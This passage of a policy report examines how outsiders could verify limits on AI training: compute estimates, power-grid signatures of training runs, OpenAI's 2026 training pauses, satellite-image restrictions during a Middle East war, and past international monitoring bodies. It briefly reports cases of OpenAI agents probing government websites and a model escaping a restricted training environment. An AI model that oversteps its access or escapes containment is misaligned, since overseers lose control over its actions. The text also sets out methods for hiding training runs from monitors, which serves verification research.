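Epoch AI estimates that an xAI training run used 310 GWh of electricity and cost $490 million. It got the same cost from rental prices as from the price of the hardware and electricity, but both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't show that this estimate is right. Epoch AI warns that the hours rest largely on public statements from xAI that are "often vague."

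Satellite images help only a little here. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024, so 246 million H100-hours would have taken the whole cluster 102 days. xAI evidently had enough chips for a run of that size, but it could have used them for something else during those months.

Estimates for Anthropic's models are weaker still. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, based on comments that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars." It labeled this estimate low-precision. Epoch had no cost figure for Claude Opus 4, so it inferred a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ from the likely size of earlier models. It chose 1.5 × 10²⁶ and labeled that estimate speculative. The threshold of 10²⁶ lies inside that range, so an outsider could not have told whether Opus 4 was above it.

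Researchers could rank GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 by training compute without a firm number for either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more. The argument depends on post-training, which refines a model after pretraining. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. From late 2024, new post-training techniques let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors and had little time to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

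This is a plausible reading of the company's incentives, but nobody has measured either run. If it is right, a monitor who looked only for the largest training run would have missed GPT-5, even though it was better at many useful tasks than the model from the larger run.

In September 2025, Epoch AI thought OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Yet in July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Larger runs may well have taken place since then, but there seems to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026.

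### Why newer training methods weaken both formulas

The first formula assumes that a model learns from a fixed set of text. In reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of post-training, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The model has to generate each attempt before it can learn from it, which takes the same kind of computation as inference. To account for this computation, outsiders would need to know the number and length of the attempts, which developers seldom publish.

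Leaving post-training out of compute estimates made little difference in 2024. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to post-train V3, or 0.2 percent of the total. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for the new techniques tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 5,000 chip-hours would exceed V3's entire pretraining in about 11 months. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could last much longer than a year.

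The hardware formula is less accurate for reinforcement learning, which alternates between generating text and updating the model, because the two use chips differently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives 40 percent utilization for training and 20 percent for inference as an illustration. An analyst who assumed 40 percent for a stage that was mostly text generation could overestimate its compute by almost a factor of two.

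Synthetic data is training text written by another model. Epoch AI asks whether a小 model's compute total should include the compute that went into a larger model that wrote its training text. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, but its published hours cover only V3's own training. Under a treaty that limits compute per model, a developer could keep every model below the limit on paper by choosing which model to count the compute toward, so an outsider would need to know the counting rules as well as the reported totals.

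Training can also take place at several sites. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the compute for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster," so the company had to train it across several. The number of chips in the largest building is therefore no longer a safe upper limit on the size of a run. An outsider would have to add up the chips at every site that could have taken part, and the total might include many that weren't used in the run.

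Company-wide totals don't solve this problem, because final training runs use only a small part of developers' compute. Epoch AI found from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. It estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute that year. Its figures suggest that the final training run for GPT-4.5 cost between $200 million and $500 million, or 4 to 10 percent of that spending. OpenAI could have doubled the size of the run without changing its total spending on research compute by much.

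### What power, heat and grid data reveal

Training produces a regular pattern in electricity use. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate almost in lockstep, pause to exchange results, and calculate again. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for protecting the grid from the resulting power swings, reports that an H100 chip's power draw drops by about 80 percent almost instantly when it pauses. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled a cycle that repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. They chose that range partly because grid monitoring reports had linked AI data centers to oscillations of about one per second. Inference usually has no such regular cycle, since users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

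In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether they could use this beat to tell training from inference with a single power meter for a whole data center. They simulated a site where one large job, either training or inference, took up 90 percent of the computing and smaller jobs shared the rest. Their detector followed the beat as it sped up and slowed down, much as physicists search for faint gravitational waves whose frequency drifts. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training runs, the detector recognized at least 96 percent of them from five minutes of data.

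The detector also gave a false alarm in one percent of the five-minute windows without a large training run, or about three times a day at a site with no such run. Combining a whole day's readings cut the rate to about one false alarm per thousand site-days. In tests of ways to hide training, the most successful method escaped detection for a day in 13 percent of runs, but in small experiments it needed 93 percent more compute to train an equally good model. That expense might deter a company but not a government determined to break an agreement.

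The results come from simulations because measurements from large data centers are proprietary. The researchers based the training half of their model on published studies but had to design the inference half themselves. The detector finds a regular cycle, but some inference has one too, for example when a company runs a large batch of stored requests through a model. The detector also can't measure how large a training run is, which an agreement with a compute limit would require.

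An electricity meter has to take at least two readings a second to reliably detect training runs. At one reading a second, the detector found only a third of the runs, and at one every two seconds it did no better than chance. Monthly bills and hourly grid statistics are therefore far too coarse. They could show that a site used as much electricity as a run like Grok 4's would need, but a site that answered users' questions all month might use the same amount.

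Sensors on the public grid are faster. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), a US report, finds that the standard instruments record slow oscillations very well and faster ones less accurately. Training causes relatively slow oscillations. Some sensors are also cheap and simple to install. Electronics360's *Compact device gauges grid stability* (2026) describes one that plugs into a wall outlet and builds on an American network of about 200 sensors. A foreign government could in principle plug one in at its embassy. But an oscillation at a wall outlet might come from any large data center on the same grid, or from something else, and no published study seems to have identified an individual training run this way.

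The signal may also disappear before it reaches the grid. Power companies dislike these swings, which can damage equipment, so data center operators have reason to remove them. *EasyRider* proposes hardware in each rack that spreads a sudden drop in power over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that makes chips draw extra power during the pauses, which removed the pulses completely on a large training cluster. An operator that installs such a system to satisfy its power company also hides this signal from outsiders, even if it isn't trying to conceal its training.

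Heat is a less promising way to identify training. Thermal images can show whether a building or a turbine is running, as they did in Memphis. But a satellite records a single moment, and the water and metal in a cooling system would smooth out changes that last less than a second. No published study seems to have distinguished training from inference using satellite thermal images.

### OpenAI's training pauses

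Two OpenAI announcements in 2026 let outsiders test how much they can learn about training runs. On August 18, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported this in TIME. OpenAI announced a second pause in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects it with agents that had probed government websites in unexpected ways. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) follows OpenAI's incident report, which links the pause to a separate escape from a restricted training environment on September 20.

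Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed either pause. The news stories rely on OpenAI's own statements, and no analyst appears to have published a satellite image, power reading or grid record that supports or contradicts them. The statements may still be true, since OpenAI admitted that its new security measures had caused significant costs and delays, which it had little obvious reason to invent. But a government that doubted the company had no way to check.

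Images would probably not have helped even someone who had ordered them in advance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations in August. It also expanded its automatic monitoring, which added an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored. Chips freed from one job could be used for another, so the fans at Abilene might have kept turning at the same speed. OpenAI also rents computing at several sites and did not say where the paused runs would have taken place.

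A fast power meter at the right site might have shown a strong beat disappear in August and return later. That would have been ambiguous, because the smaller runs also have beats and a meter can't show which model is producing one. The cloud companies that house OpenAI's chips could presumably have noticed a change in activity, but they are also regime insiders.

A promise to pause training is much harder for outsiders to check than a promise not to build data centers. A new data center takes months to construct and remains visible for years, while a pause in training may last two weeks and leave no trace outside the building.

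### What has to come from inside

Verification researchers mostly accept that checking compliance with a limit on training requires some access to the data center. Kimpson and colleagues list several possible sources of information. Chips could keep records of their activity for inspectors to examine. Network taps could record the data that chips exchange, which would help show whether they were working on a single large job. Inspectors could interview staff, and whistleblowers could report violations.

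Each source requires trust in something the operator controls. With chip records, for example, the operator's own software reads the chips' measurements, so the operator might falsify them. Preventing that would take tamper-resistant hardware and monitoring software that, according to Kimpson and colleagues, do not exist yet. Operators can also disguise training. Research that Kimpson and colleagues cite used the chips' measurements to identify training with 98 percent accuracy, but only 43 to 87 percent in the hardest cases of deliberate disguise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise notes that earlier studies had sorted workloads successfully, but only where nobody was trying to fool them.

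An inspector could avoid this problem by bringing separate instruments. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current while the chip trained and ran 17 AI models and performed 25 other tasks. From five seconds of data, they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Unlike the data center simulations, these were real measurements, but they came from only one chip. The method requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

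Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place, because the energy an operation uses depends on the kind of arithmetic, the data and the chip's settings. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. They assumed a perfect meter and an operator who had declared some of its work and might be hiding more. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of everything the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips work faster in some formats than in others. The worst case may not be achievable, but the researchers found a schedule that hid at least 41 percent.

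More access reduced the uncertainty considerably. Under the tightest restrictions on the operator, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the inspector could lower the limit to 5.9 percent. An excluded state with only a meter would be near the upper end of this range.

Operators also have legitimate reasons to refuse such instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier research in which outsiders used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even text that users had typed. A leading AI power could therefore argue that inspectors might use a probe to steal its companies' secrets. A slow meter on the building's power supply would expose much less, but inspectors would also learn less from it.

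If an agreement did allow meters, it would have to settle who could turn them off. The Soviet Union claimed the right to have the American seismometers in Kazakhstan turned off. An operator with the same right over a meter could have it turned off before a large training run and turned back on afterward.

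## The 2026 restrictions on satellite images of the Middle East

Most of the findings about silos and data centers depended on commercial satellite images, which companies can stop selling. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, two leading American suppliers began restricting images of the Middle East. Some of these restrictions were still in force at the end of November.

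### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

On the first day of the war, February 28, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. About 175 people died, most of them children. President Trump denied that the missile was American, but several news organizations concluded from satellite images and videos that it probably was. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) notes that a US military investigation reportedly reached the same conclusion. Many of the satellite images came from Planet, whose daily coverage had revealed the silos at Yumen.

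On March 6 Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. It soon extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and the bases of American allies. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) dates the extension to March 11, but Planet notified customers of it on March 9, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026). A Planet spokesperson said at the time that no government had required the change.

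On April 4, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all suppliers to "voluntarily" withhold images of the region indefinitely. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) reports that Planet agreed to do so until the conflict ended. The company would release images taken since March 9 only case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

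Around the beginning of July, Planet restored access to images of almost 800 sites in Iran. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site that relayed a BBC report, says the images confirmed heavy damage to Iranian bases, missile sites and ammunition depots. Images of Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza remained restricted. Restoring the images of Iran first fits the security explanation, since Iran already knows where its own bases are. It also let the public see what American strikes had done to Iran while much of the region with American bases remained hidden.

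The restrictions had shrunk by late 2026 but had not ended. On October 6, the image reseller Apollo Mapping wrote in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks. In November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that restrictions still covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where the United States officially has no forces. On November 30, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) also listed Gaza and southern Lebanon as restricted, where images help researchers assess harm to civilians.

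The other supplier, Vantor (formerly Maxar), limited who could order new images or buy old ones of areas where American and allied forces were operating or that an enemy was targeting. Vantor said it had made this decision itself, under a years-old policy. It also told Reuters that the US government had not contacted it, according to The American Bazaar (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the government had asked every supplier, unless officials saw no need to ask a company already doing what they wanted.

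In March Vantor promised to keep supplying journalists with images of Iran without delay. But The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* notes that the company had never given news outlets images of American or allied forces. A newsroom that relied on Vantor could therefore show damage to Iranian bases but not to American ones.

### Shutter control without an order

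American satellite operators have needed a federal license since 1992. The license allows the government to order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control that the government has never formally used. CJR explains that the constitutional protection of the press largely doesn't apply to such an order, because it is addressed to a satellite operator and not to a publisher.

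New rules in 2020 narrowed the government's power to restrict satellite images. The government acknowledged that foreign satellites can supply much of the same data, and it limited any restriction to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary." A formal order to withhold images of Iran and the Gulf states indefinitely would have been hard to reconcile with that limit. A voluntary request didn't have to meet the limit, and there was no order to challenge in court.

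Planet had good reasons to agree. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher specializing in open satellite data, says in Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) that image companies are very sensitive to pressure from Washington because the US government is their main customer. Planet's defense and intelligence business grew by more than 50 percent in 2025. Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* (2026) adds that companies comply to avoid penalties under their licenses, though it cites no evidence that Planet feared such penalties.

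The US government had used its position as a customer before. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. That would be much harder today, because many companies in many countries operate such satellites.

In 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified images that the US government had bought from commercial suppliers. The suspension was a foreign policy decision, part of President Trump's pause in aid and intelligence to Ukraine, rather than an attempt to keep images from an enemy. An excluded state that got its images through the US government could lose access in the same way if the two governments fell out over AI.

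The US government may make its control over satellite images more formal. Abdel-Ghani reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.

### Whether images help an enemy aim

Planet said it restricted the images because Iran might use fresh ones to attack American and allied forces and civilians. Iran was firing missiles and drones at bases in the region, and some specialists thought it could be obtaining commercial images through other states, according to AsiaOne's *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*. However, CJR says there is no evidence that Iran's forces used images from an American supplier. Iran also has its own sources, including a satellite it acquired in 2024 from the Chinese company that built it.

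Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepts that commercial images could help an enemy choose targets, but argues that a two-week delay solves the problem. He suspects that the government wanted the indefinite hold because open sources had revealed embarrassing things about the war. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy nonprofit, also thought the hold had more effect on what Americans could learn than on the battlefield. In *'It probably will start a precedent'*, an article on Space.com, she says this appears to be the first time that suppliers have withheld images of such a large region.

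Lair's argument is strong for ships, aircraft and troops, which will usually have moved after two weeks. It is weaker for a radar station or a fuel depot, because a two-week-old image could still show Iran which of its strikes had missed. But older images already showed where fixed sites were, and Iran had its own pictures of the damage. The indefinite hold therefore probably added little protection beyond that of the two-week delay. This doesn't prove that the motive was to avoid embarrassment. Officials in a war may prefer to be cautious, and the agencies involved declined to comment or did not respond.

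Even a short delay hampered journalists. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still dispute what happened. A two-week delay would barely affect people who monitor data centers, but an indefinite hold would leave them with only old images.

### Data centers as possible targets

A government could object that Epoch AI's public database of large AI data centers helps an enemy or a saboteur find targets. Data centers can't move, so delaying images by two weeks would not reduce that risk. A government that took the risk seriously might therefore want to withhold images of data centers permanently.

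Data center locations are seldom secret, since companies announce most of them. A country that could hit a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia with a missile would very likely have its own satellite images. Published analysis would be more useful to a small group of saboteurs, since it shows which buildings are running and where the substation and cooling equipment are. Researchers could reduce that risk by publishing a site's estimated capacity without the labeled images, but other governments could not then check the estimate and would have to trust the researchers.

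The US government could justify withholding images by reusing the national security argument it made in the Mississippi lawsuit over xAI's turbines. Vantor has restricted images of American bases and other sensitive sites for years, so it might only have to add some data centers to its list.

The 2026 restrictions also applied outside the war zone. Apollo Mapping says customers encountered no-delivery zones in parts of Europe and North America. It doesn't name the places, and nothing suggests the zones included data centers. Epoch AI, which buys its high-resolution images from commercial suppliers, updated its database throughout the year.

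### What investigators used instead

Much of the work moved to Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation program, whose Sentinel satellites supply free images. The *New York Times* used them to show how Israel had destroyed towns in southern Lebanon. In May, Reuters found a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometers near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. The investigative group Bellingcat used radar data from Sentinel-1 to map damage across Iran and the Gulf.

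These methods remained useful through the autumn. *Likely oil slicks in Strait of Hormuz after US tanker strikes* (Al-Monitor, 2026) describes Copernicus images that showed brownish streaks on the water after American attacks on tankers. *Eye in the sky* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that a Sentinel-2 image showed 19 transfers of oil or gas between ships off Oman in one day.

Oil slicks and tankers are visible at ten-meter resolution. Coarse images can also show that buildings have collapsed, but usually not what kind of buildings they were or which weapon hit them. Some journalists went to European, South American and Asian suppliers for sharper images. The European company Airbus charges a few hundred dollars per image. *New Lines Magazine* bought images from Airbus for an investigation of Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran.

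The most ambitious substitute came from Iran, whose government had released satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on sites used by the United States and its partners. Because Iran had an interest in exaggerating the damage, *Washington Post* reporters laid the images over the latest high-resolution Planet images they could get and compared them with lower-resolution ones from Copernicus. The comparison suggested that the Iranian images were genuine. The reporters also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that the Iranian images did not show.

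The *Post* counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. The US government has not published a full count to compare this with. The figure may be too low, because Iran chose which images to release and Planet's images stopped in early March. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that newer Planet images would have made the analysis more precise and removed any doubt about whether the Iranian images were genuine.

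The *Post* could test an adversary's images because it had trustworthy older images of the same bases. An excluded state could prepare in the same way by buying sharp images of important data centers before a blackout. But the method also requires an adversary that has satellite images and wants to publish them. Forged images are also a growing problem for this kind of work. *Internazionale* reports that Google Earth introduced an AI tool that could produce fake satellite images, then withdrew it after criticism. Henk van Ess, an open-source expert, had used the tool to create an image of a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater.

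### The American request to Europe

The United States got the European Union to restrict Copernicus, which is outside American jurisdiction. On May 26 American officials asked Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, to delay images of the Gulf. The EU agreed in July, after the United States had resumed its attacks on Iran, according to The Straits Times' *EU grants US request to delay release of satellite images over Gulf*. The Council of the EU (2026) instructed the European Commission to delay the release of Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data on part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours.

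A one-day delay for one stretch of sea is a small restriction compared with Planet's, but it is more significant as a precedent because Copernicus normally gives everyone free and open access. A Commission spokesperson called the delay a technical measure and said many satellite operators do the same, according to Antena 3's *UE întârzie, la cererea SUA, publicarea imaginilor din Golful Oman* (2026). The delay may not have been the first such case. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* had earlier found sudden gaps in Sentinel-2 images of the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking ships.

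It is also unclear how long the delay lasted. On July 29, the Council of the EU's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), a one-sentence correction, declared the publication of the decision null and void. It gave no reason and did not mention whether the delay would continue. The EU may have withdrawn the decision or only regretted making it public.

### MizarVision and other rival suppliers

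American restrictions did not stop Chinese companies from publishing satellite images. One of them, MizarVision, published detailed images of US military activity during the war. On May 8, after those images had appeared, the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese firms, which it accused of supplying satellite images to Iran. The sanctions may still discourage foreign banks, researchers and governments from paying such companies for images.

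Internazionale quotes Ballinger as saying that Iran can get the images it wants from Chinese satellites despite the American restrictions, while researchers lack reliable access. Iran is at war and is a partner of China, so Chinese suppliers had a reason to help it. A small state that wanted to count cooling units in Texas might also find a willing Chinese seller. It would do better with an American seller if it wanted images of a data center in Inner Mongolia, as the researchers who found the silos did.

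This arrangement works as long as the two leading AI powers want to expose each other. If they ran an AI regime together, both might prefer to keep outsiders from looking closely, and each could press its own companies to restrict images. Excluded states would need suppliers in other countries. Airbus is the obvious candidate, but it would not tell CJR whether it was limiting images of the Middle East, and the EU's response to the American request suggests that European governments can also be persuaded to cooperate.

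A state could probably still buy from other suppliers the few sharp images a year that it needs to check a known data center. Finding an unknown site, as researchers did at Yumen, is much harder without Planet, because no other commercial company photographs nearly all of the world's land every day. Copernicus also covers large areas, but less often and in less detail.

Competition may make American companies more reluctant to withhold images. Antena 3 reports that in May, European companies said they were gaining customers among energy traders, insurers, shipping firms and news organizations that had used American images to watch the Strait of Hormuz. But the restrictions have not visibly hurt Planet's sales. Asianet Newsable's *Planet Labs CEO Says Geopolitical Shifts, AI Are Reshaping Space Business* reports that Planet's revenue rose by 58 percent in the second quarter, with defense as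 the strongest source of growth. If Planet earns more from defense ministries than it loses from newsrooms, it has little financial reason to refuse the next request to withhold images.

### Governments that buy their own satellites

Some governments have decided to rely less on buying images. Japan has agreed to buy satellites from Planet, Germany is paying for a separate fleet, and Planet is developing systems for Sweden. Under these deals, Planet builds and launches the satellites, then hands control to the government. Interest in such purchases had already grown after Ukraine lost access to American images in 2025.

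Germany also signed a different kind of contract, with Planet Labs. The company's *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) announces that German civil authorities will have a reserved share of Planet's satellite capacity and a data platform hosted in Europe. The reserved share protects Germany from having to compete with other customers for the same satellites. The contract may offer less protection from US government restrictions than owning a satellite would, because Planet is an American company that needs American licenses.

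A government that owns a satellite controls what it photographs and who sees the images. But a few satellites can't match Planet's daily coverage, so they are better suited to watching known data centers than to searching a continent. The first buyers are also wealthy American allies, which may not want to publish images that embarrass the United States. Most excluded states could not afford their own fleet and would benefit from Germany's or Japan's only if those governments shared the images. Some groups therefore want satellites that serve many users. The nonprofit Common Space, for example, plans one for journalists and aid organizations.

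Landsat, the free American alternative, is also at risk. The Trump administration has cut funding for the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether private companies could take over the program. Landsat images are too coarse to show cooling fans, but they can show new construction. If a commercial operator took over, the US government could ask it to withhold images, as it asked Planet to.

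## Monitoring bodies meant to serve all states

Few excluded states can afford their own satellites, so most would have to rely on someone else for monitoring. They would need to know who chooses what the monitor looks at and who can stop its work. In 1978 France proposed a United Nations agency that would eventually run satellites for its member states. The Landmine Monitor, which campaign groups started in the late 1990s, has no official powers and publishes a yearly account of landmine use, clearance and casualties worldwide.

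### Acting for those who cannot impose sanctions

If accountability requires a sanction, weak states cannot hold strong ones accountable. In *Accountability in an Unequal World*, Rubenstein (2007) starts from this problem and looks for a second-best solution, because inequality is unlikely to disappear soon. In what she calls surrogate accountability, a third party acts for people too weak to impose a sanction themselves. For example, consumers in a rich country might boycott a clothing company that mistreats workers in a poor one.

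Rubenstein argues that surrogate accountability, her own proposal, provides only some of the benefits of standard accountability and is usually inferior to it, although it has some advantages. *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance* examines labor rights programs in which consumers and activists act on behalf of workers in poorer countries, and finds that the workers do not always seem to welcome the results. One weakness of this arrangement is that the workers can't replace the consumers if the consumers demand the wrong thing.

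Rubenstein's later paper, *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, argues that the danger with groups such as Oxfam is that they might misuse their power, and that it is irrelevant that nobody elected them. She opens with a 2010 US law that two campaign groups, ENOUGH and Global Witness, had promoted. The law, passed by a Congress that Congolese miners could not vote for, requires companies to show that their minerals either did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or did not contribute to the conflict there.

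A monitor has a milder form of power in choosing which countries to examine and how to present uncertain figures. It usually supplies only information, so an excluded state would still need someone to impose a consequence.

### France's plan for a satellite agency

In 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph almost any place they chose, and they used their satellites to check their arms agreements with each other. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed the International Satellite Monitoring Agency on May 25 of that year, at a UN special session on disarmament. In a memorandum, the French Government (1978) set out three stages:

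- The agency would open a center to process images supplied by the countries that had satellites.
- It would build ground stations to receive data directly from those countries' satellites.
- It would operate its own satellites.

Until the third stage, the agency would have depended on the two powers it was most likely to investigate. Spain pointed out that the agency, even with its own satellites, would not be fully independent unless it also had its own rockets and launch sites.

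The plan also gave suspected countries a good deal of control. A state could ask for an investigation if it had good reason to believe that another state had broken an agreement they shared, or if the other state's conduct threatened its security, but the agency would need the other state's consent. The UN Security Council could also act, but the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto there. The agency could help monitor existing treaties only if every party agreed. These rules removed much of the advantage of satellites, which can photograph a country without its permission.

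### Whether it would have worked, and at what cost

In December 1978 the General Assembly voted 121–0, with 18 abstentions, to study the idea of a satellite monitoring agency. A group of government experts began work the following May, and the United Nations published the final report, *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency*, in 1981. The report concluded that nothing in international law prohibited such an organization from monitoring by satellite (quoted in Dorn, *Peacekeeping Satellites*, 1987).

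Hashimoto (1994), in *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, reports that the experts also recommended an image resolution of three to five meters for watching large areas and half a meter for a close look. An analyst would need three-meter resolution to notice a missile site, 1.5 meters to recognize it as one and 0.3 meters to describe it in detail. Forty years after those recommendations, the researchers who found China's silo fields worked in much the same way, searching three-meter images and using sharper ones for details.

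Cost was a more serious difficulty. In a written answer to Parliament, recorded in Hansard (1980), the British government gave France's estimate as £667 million to £696 million over five to ten years, plus about £90 million a year in operating costs. If the agency had paid full operating costs from the start, its yearly cost would have been between

£667 million / 10 + £90 million ≈ £157 million

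and

£696 million / 5 + £90 million ≈ £229 million.

The UN's budget for 1979 was about £224 million, so the American warning that the agency might cost as much as the UN itself was reasonable for the faster schedule. *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations* (Dorn, 1986) instead compares the cost with world arms spending and puts it at well under 1 percent of the annual total. Both comparisons can be right. The money existed, but most of it was in the budgets of defense ministries, which had little reason to give it to the UN.

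### Why the superpowers opposed the agency

The United Nations' *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979) contains 38 governments' replies to the proposal. Most were favorable, and Dorn lists 21 governments that expressed no reservations, including India, Kenya, Mexico and Sweden. Austria made the most direct case for states without satellites, arguing that nearly every state effectively could not observe the nuclear forces that endangered them all, and that this was a main cause of distrust. It wanted independent experts, free of political instructions, to analyze the images.

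The supporters disagreed about who should see the results. Romania wanted the agency to send its findings to every state and to the public. Spain wanted safeguards to stop members from using the data to endanger another country. Yugoslavia thought the agency's activities should be acceptable to the countries under observation, which would have given those countries influence over it.

The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable" and gave several reasons. Requiring members to reach consensus on what to photograph and what the images meant would paralyze the agency. If members voted instead, many states would not accept the outcome on matters of national security. Disputes over whether someone had cheated could weaken public support for disarmament. Interpreting images often requires other kinds of intelligence, which the agency would not have. Countries with spy satellites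 would not hand over images that revealed what those satellites could do.

Some of these objections were strong. Analysts who study AI data centers also need more than images, and a UN committee that had to vote on the number of chips in a Chinese or American building might well produce a political compromise. But the objections apply less to a body that publishes images and lets each government draw its own conclusions.

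Stansfield Turner, who directed the Central Intelligence Agency at the time and supported the American position, later gave a simpler explanation. According to Dorn, Turner wrote in 1985 that the United States had wanted to keep for itself information that France and other countries could not collect. By then he had decided this was a mistake, because other countries were building satellites anyway. This is one official's recollection, but he had no obvious reason to make his own government look worse.

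The Soviet Union abstained in the first two votes and voted against the plan in 1982. It argued that the agency would monitor countries without any link to actual disarmament, and that the agency's legal status was unclear. Only Cuba and the United States had opposed the plan in their 1979 replies, and Cuba had warned that monitoring must not become interference in states' internal affairs.

### How the proposal lapsed

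The General Assembly never rejected the agency. Its second special session on disarmament, in 1982, did not formally discuss the proposal, and the superpowers apparently blocked discussion at a UN conference on space that August. France then won a vote of 126–9, with 11 abstentions, for a report on how to carry out the plan. In October 1983 the Secretary-General replied that the Assembly would have to decide on a process and a legal framework. According to Dorn, the Assembly had not formally considered the proposal again by 1987.

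Hashimoto thinks the superpowers' opposition made the agency impossible, since only they had the necessary technology in 1978. A large majority was enough to order studies, but not a satellite. The Soviet Union proposed its own international verification agency in 1988, but that did not revive the French plan. In 1994, the closest equivalent was a satellite center in Spain that the Western European Union, a defense alliance, had opened in 1993. The center bought civilian images and planned to use a European spy satellite, but it served the alliance's members rather than all states.

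A similar agency would be much cheaper today because it could start with commercial images. At $15 per square kilometer, a monthly image of ten square kilometers around each of the 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database would cost

99 × 10 × $15 × 12 ≈ $178,000 a year.

Staff would probably cost several times as much as satellite images, but a group of small states could afford both. The states would still depend on suppliers, and in 2026 American companies withheld images of much of the Middle East.

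### How the Landmine Monitor works

The Landmine Monitor leaves governments out of its decisions, so it doesn't need them to agree. It belongs to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of NGOs that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, the year governments concluded the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch (2025) notes that it co-founded the coalition in 1992 and contributes to the Monitor's research.

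The Mine Ban Treaty requires each member to report every year on its stockpiles, mined areas and clearance work. Landmine Monitor's researchers compare these reports with news stories, casualty records and information from officials, clearance workers and campaigners. They publish a profile of each country online and a global report every year. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) was the 27th edition.

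Researchers can often count mine casualties without a government's help, but a casualty record may not show who laid the mine or when. New use by an army is therefore harder to prove than the harm mines cause. The counts are also incomplete. In June 2026, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2026) published preliminary casualty figures for 40 countries, led by Syria with 1,602 and Myanmar with 745, while its researchers were still collecting data for 2025.

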